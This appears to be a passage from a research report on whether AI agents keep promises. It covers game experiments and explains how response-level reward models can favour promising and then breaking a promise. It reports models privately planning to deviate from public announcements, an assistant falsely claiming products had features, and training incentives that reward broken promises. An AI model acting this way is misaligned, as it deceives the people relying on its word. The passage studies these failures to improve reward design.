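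The same team addressed the first of these difficulties in July. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play the games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then moved. How often the models broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word in a game that paid everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. Llama broke its word 98.6% of the time in a game where players decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go.

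Where models broke their word most often, in more than 90% of cases they had written the deviation into their private plan before announcing anything. So in those cases they had not forgotten the announcement or changed their minds. A private plan may not show everything that leads to a model's choice, but here it matched what the model did.

Over repeated rounds, some models became more honest but not kinder. In a game where players shared a restaurant bill, Claude and GPT-5.2 at first announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dishes they ordered. Llama tended to order as if the others' announcements were true. A single Llama playing with four Claudes earned an average of 0.02 points a round, while the Claudes earned 2.62 each.

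These players could not take back an announcement before they moved. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, uses a stricter definition that suits real dealings better. An agent abandons an agreement only if its commitment was specific enough to rely on and it then acted differently without warning, retraction or renegotiation. An agent that wrote to Ana on Thursday to say it could no longer send the envelope would have behaved better, even without a good excuse, than one that sent it to Ben without telling her.

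Newer models still sometimes act against what they have said. *From Apology to Action* (November 2026) describes a trial in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another trial, GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both players cooperated. These are selected exchanges, so they don't show how common either outcome is.

GPT-6.1 Sol made few impossible promises and never carried out a promise that the promisee had cancelled, which suggests that those two failures become rarer as models improve. None of the game experiments included this model. There is also less reason to expect that greater ability alone would stop models from disregarding their promises, since a more capable model that aims only at its own payout will be better at noticing when breaking its word would increase that payout.

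### The reasons that models give

Models can also reach the same verdict as people without mentioning the promise. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (August 2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases and, in some of them, to choose the principles behind their judgements. The ten principles came from a modern version of Ross's list and included harm, gratitude, reparation and promissory fidelity (keeping promises).

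In one group of cases, human annotators and models had to decide whether an excuse for not doing something was reasonable. The annotators chose promissory fidelity more often than any other principle, in 26.9% of their choices. The models chose it much less and relied more on harm, respect and justice. This was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all from 2025, and of four smaller models.

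In one example, a driver is asked whether he should pay at a toll booth and answers that he needn't because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators labelled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labelled it morally wrong. The models responded to the theft itself, while the annotators considered whether it affected the duty to pay.

The result is tentative, since only five annotators took part, all from a broadly Central European background, and they often disagreed about which principles applied. Their choices overlapped with the models' almost as much as with each other's. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its answer. Still, the three leading models matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of all cases, so anyone who compared only the verdicts would have missed how seldom the models appealed to a promise.

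## What follows for scoring AI responses one at a time

Developers train AI assistants partly by rewarding some responses more than others. Because people can't rate every response, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a rater (a person or another AI system) would prefer. If the reward model gives a higher score to a response that breaks a promise, the assistant learns to break it. Whether this happens depends largely on what the rater can see.

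### How comparisons become scores

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number, *r*, that depends on both the prompt and the response. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability:

P(response 1 beats response 2, given the prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

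The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance. The gap can be calculated from votes by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. If 70 out of 100 raters choose response 1, the gap is ln(70/30) = 0.85.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this formula as the default for training reward models on comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With 70 votes to 30, the average loss is 0.69 for a score gap of 0, 0.61 for a gap of 0.85 and 0.73 for a gap of 2, so training moves the gap towards 0.85.

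Only the difference between two responses' scores is meaningful. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the formula's probability unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the formula assumes a single number can express what raters care about and that their preferences are transitive, and that these assumptions often fail.

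Raters vote under instructions and time pressure. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A promise often sounds confident, which may help a response win.

### Where the promise is

If an assistant made a promise earlier in a conversation, developers can show the rater that conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in commercial use whose reward model takes in the developer's instructions and the conversation history along with the response. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) instructs AI raters to read the whole conversation, check the last answer against earlier turns and penalise loss of context. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also gives AI raters the conversation, but instructs them to score only the last response.

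The assistant may instead have made the promise in another conversation, by email, or in a part of a long conversation that the reward model doesn't read. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, and dropped longer conversations. If the promise is outside the text it reads, the reward model has to give the same scores whether the assistant promised something to Ana or to Ben, so it can't favour the right person in both cases, for the same reason that no Markov reward could.

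Sometimes the response being scored contains the promise. The rater may see everything that has happened so far and still not know whether the assistant will keep its word. Later responses will show that, but by then the rater will have scored the promise.

### A promised cost table

This example and its numbers are invented. Ana asks an assistant to help her write a proposal for repairing the flooded hall. The assistant could send either of two outlines, which are identical except that one adds, "I'll include a table of costs in the final version." Raters prefer the outline with the promise by 70 to 30, so its score is 0.85 higher.

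Five turns later, Ana asks for the final version. The assistant can include the table or leave it out. Raters who see only this last message prefer the version without the table by 60 to 40 because it is shorter and easier to read, so that version scores ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher. This report's table sets the lower score in each comparison at 0 and adds the two scores together.

| What the assistant does | Outline | Final version | Total | Total with 0.5 off for a broken promise | Total with 1 off for a broken promise |
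|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises the table, then leaves it out | 0.85 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Promises the table, then includes it | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Makes no promise, leaves it out | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Makes no promise, includes it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant gets the highest total score by promising the table and then leaving it out, although no rater preferred a broken promise. Each group of raters compared two messages and chose reasonably between them. Even if the developer rewards each message separately instead of adding the scores, the assistant learns to make the promise in the first message and omit the table from the last.

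A penalty on the pair of messages can correct this. Any penalty above 0.41 makes keeping the promise score higher than breaking it. But with a penalty of 0.5, making the promise and breaking it still scores 0.76, compared with 0.41 for never making it, so an assistant that will leave the table out anyway still gains by promising it. To remove that advantage, the penalty has to be larger than the 0.85 that the promise earned.

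The penalty also has to depend on both messages. If the developer subtracted 0.5 from the score of every final version without a cost table, an assistant that had promised nothing would score 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09 for leaving the table out and 0 for including it, so it would learn to put cost tables in proposals whose readers had no use for them.

### An apology for an earlier error

Suppose the assistant also told Ana that the grant deadline was in June when it was actually in May, and she missed it. She now asks for a letter to the funder. One reply admits that the assistant gave her the wrong date, apologises and drafts the letter. Another only drafts the letter. Raters who don't see the earlier messages can't tell what the apology is for, and might prefer the plain letter by 65 to 35, a log-odds gap of 0.62. Showing them those messages could reverse the preference without a penalty on any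 pair, because the error is already in the conversation.

Raters who can't see the past might also make the opposite mistake of rewarding apologies in general, which would teach the assistant to apologise for errors it didn't make.

An apology also usually implies that the assistant will now use the right date. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledged a correction with how often they changed their behaviour. The overall difference was small, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its behaviour slightly more often than it acknowledged the correction. The gap was clearest in coding tasks, where an early assumption becomes part of the program's structure. A rater can see at once if the wrong date turns up again in the letter, but will already have scored the apology if it turns up three messages later.

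### What one response can show

A rater can often tell whether the assistant could keep its promise from a single response and a description of the assistant's tools and of when it runs, as Tang and colleagues showed with reminders. If the assistant has no way of finding out what the repairs cost, a rater can immediately mark down its promise of a cost table. The rater can also see whether the promise is definite enough for Ana to rely on. But if the assistant can produce the table, the outline doesn't show whether it will.

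Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much a rating can miss when people give it too early. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings that the customers gave after seeing a simulated result of their purchase. In one example, the first assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had one, when neither did.

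Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the assistants and rate them out of 5, first after the conversation and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| Assistant trained on | Rating straight after the conversation | Rating once buyers knew the result | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings given after a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

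The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. The study concerned claims about products that were already false when the assistant made them, but a rater who sees only a promise is in much the same position as these customers, because the promise of a table pleases people before they have one.

### What each view asks of a scorer

If promises bind in their own right, as Ross thought, a scorer needs to know whether the assistant promised Ana the table and whether she has released it from the promise, but not how disappointed she would be. Ross would also object if the assistant replaced the table with a chart she liked slightly better, since it owed her the table. People who doubt that an assistant can make real promises might still want it to behave as if it could, and would need the same information.

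An act consequentialist would score results. The method Liang and colleagues used suits this view because it asks people how things turned out. If Ana has forgotten about the table and the funder doesn't want one, the assistant loses no points for leaving it out. If she wrongly thinks the assistant also promised her a chart, her disappointment over the chart counts as much as her disappointment over the table. The scorer needs to know what she expects and how the proposal fares, and the promise matters only as evidence about those things.

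For Rawls or Hooker, the developer who writes the scoring instructions is like a legislator, and the rater is like a judge. The developer can ask which instructions would do the most good over millions of conversations, and may conclude that people get more from assistants whose word they can rely on. The rater then asks only whether the assistant promised the table and included it. A rater who instead asked whether this particular breach was harmless would often have to guess, and would be judging in the way Rawls warned against.

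Hooker's point that every exception makes a rule harder to learn also applies to scoring instructions. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models met every requirement in 76% of tasks with one to three requirements, but in only 28% of tasks with 15 to 20. The share of individual requirements they met stayed between 84% and 93%. A developer who adds a separate instruction for every kind of excuse can therefore expect more responses to get at least one instruction wrong.

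A consequentializer would count the broken promise as part of the outcome, as the penalty in the cost-table example does. Rubrics, or lists of weighted scoring criteria, already give developers a convenient way to do this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as the weighted sum of the scores on all the criteria. Some rubrics include criteria with negative weights. "Leaves out something the assistant promised earlier" could be one of these, and giving it a weight amounts to following Dreier's recipe.

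The difficulties with that recipe also apply here. A penalty for breaking promises is safer than a reward for keeping them. A developer who runs a team of assistants also has to score each one on its own promises. Otherwise one assistant may break its promise to Ana so that two others can keep theirs.

### What the number can stand for

Adding a penalty to a score treats a promise as a quantity. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which moral ideas a reward can express. They rule out rightness, because rewards come in degrees and an act is either right or wrong. A reward can better express how good an act is in some respect, or how strong a reason there is for it. Whether the act is right then depends on whether it belongs to the best overall policy.

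An ordinary reward function allows only one respect in which acts can be good, but promises and harms seem to be different kinds of reason. Knoks and Slavkovik, like Ross, think an outweighed promise still matters. If you save a drowning child and so miss a dinner you promised a friend, the promise explains why you feel you should apologise.

A single score can hide the fact that the assistant owes someone an explanation for not keeping a promise. Suppose the cost table would reveal a supplier's confidential prices, which counts 2 against including it, while the promise to Ana counts 0.5 in favour. The total is −1.5, so the assistant should leave the table out. The total would also be −1.5 if there had been no promise and the prices had been slightly less sensitive, but then the assistant would not owe Ana an explanation. A scorer could add a criterion for the explanation, but would have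 to know about the promise to apply it.

One remedy is to keep several rewards separate. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss one such system, in which the agent satisfies its values in a fixed order of importance. They point out that the order should sometimes change. Saving a child matters more than keeping a dinner date, but in other situations a promise can matter more than somebody's welfare.

Another remedy is to give the agent reasons as well as scores. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, observes that encoding ethics in the reward tends to fit a consequentialist theory, because the reward attaches numbers to the results of acts. Dargasz built a simulated delivery robot that learns rules linking facts to obligations, such as that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. If the robot ignores a drowning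 person, a moral judge tells it which reason it overlooked.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general design in which one component works out which kinds of action are permissible and another pursues the task within those limits. A kind of action can cover a whole sequence of steps, so "keeping a promise" could be one. The feedback tells the agent what it should have done and why, for example "You should have included the cost table, because you had promised it." This is closer to Ross's account than a score is, but whoever gives the feedback must still know about the promise. The paper illustrates the design with an imagined AI therapist and leaves a full test for later work.

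### In defence of scoring single responses

The best defence of response-level scoring is that it lets the rater consider the past, since the score depends on the prompt and the prompt can contain the whole conversation. In the cost-table example, suppose the second group of raters had read the earlier messages and preferred the version with the table by 80 to 20. The table would then add ln(80/20) = 1.39 to the response's score, so response-level scoring would teach the assistant to include it without any separate penalty.

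If this works, the first group's votes are also less worrying. Its members can't see whether the assistant will keep its promise, but they are right to prefer the outline that includes a promise if later training has taught the assistant to keep its promises. Training it separately to make promises and to keep them, by scoring one message at a time, could produce a reliable assistant.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn this way. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studied conversations in which users add, change and withdraw requirements, for example by asking for bullet points and later dropping that request. A withdrawn requirement resembles a promise the promisee has released you from. Varshney and Yadav first trained Llama 3.1 8B to list which requirements were in force and which the user had withdrawn. On familiar kinds of requirement, it got this list exactly right 92%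 of the time. But its responses followed 26% of the withdrawn requirements, up from 11% before training.

They then trained it on 931 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair followed the same conversation, and in most pairs the worse one obeyed a withdrawn requirement. The rate fell to 4%. On a test that included unfamiliar kinds of requirement, it fell to 9%, down from 13% before training. Training only on pairs about requirements still in force made the problem worse. So comparing single responses taught the model to respect a release, but only when the comparisons were about releases. The training also made the model somewhat worse at other tests of following instructions.

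Single responses are also easier to label. Li and colleagues note that comparing two long conversations takes people much more time and effort than comparing two answers, which is why most preference data contain pairs that differ only in the last turn. The labels are clearer too, because a rater's preference for one 20-message conversation over another doesn't show which message made the difference. *MICA* (2026), a study of training for emotional support conversations, makes this criticism of methods that give a whole dialogue one reward, and combines immediate rewards with longer-term ones.

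The defence is weaker for qualities that only a series of responses can have. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a role-playing assistant that ends every message to a distressed user with a question. Each message seems attentive, but the whole conversation is mechanical. The study compared AI ratings of five models with the ratings of three people who had held 50-turn conversations with those models. An AI rater that scored whole conversations agreed with the people on the order of 83% of pairs of models when judging how well the models interacted. A version that scored one turn at a time agreed on 20%, which is worse than guessing. When judging whether responses fitted the earlier conversation, the figures were 73% and 63%. Keeping a promise is more like fitting the earlier conversation, since a rater can check it by comparing one response with the record.

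Zhang and colleagues also apply the comparison formula to ten-turn stretches that continue the same conversation. In the cost-table example, raters could then directly compare "promised the table and included it" with "promised the table and left it out". Li and colleagues found an easier way to get some of the benefit. They had one AI system write pairs of conversations that differed in quality at several turns, and added 31,000 of these to 73,000 ordinary pairs. The resulting reward model picked responses that led to better three-turn conversations, although the judge was the same AI system that wrote the extra pairs. The reward model did no worse on a standard test made up mostly of single responses.

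Scoring whole stretches of a conversation matters most for teaching an assistant when to make a promise. Suppose the cost table would take the assistant so long that Ana would miss another deadline. Raters of the outline would still reward the promise, and raters of the final version would still reward keeping it. Neither group would use what happened later to judge whether the assistant should have made the promise. Scoring responses one at a time can therefore teach an assistant to keep its promises while still encouraging it to make too many.

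Even when the rater has the whole conversation, a penalty works only if the rater notices the breach. Xu and colleagues had three AI raters score the same responses. Any two of them agreed on 94% to 96% of criteria, but since about 90% of criteria passed anyway, the agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance. With a penalty of 0.5 in the cost-table example, a rater who made no false accusations would have to catch about 82% of broken promises for keeping promises to score higher on average than breaking them. With a larger penalty, the rater could miss more breaches, but each false accusation would lower the assistant's score more.
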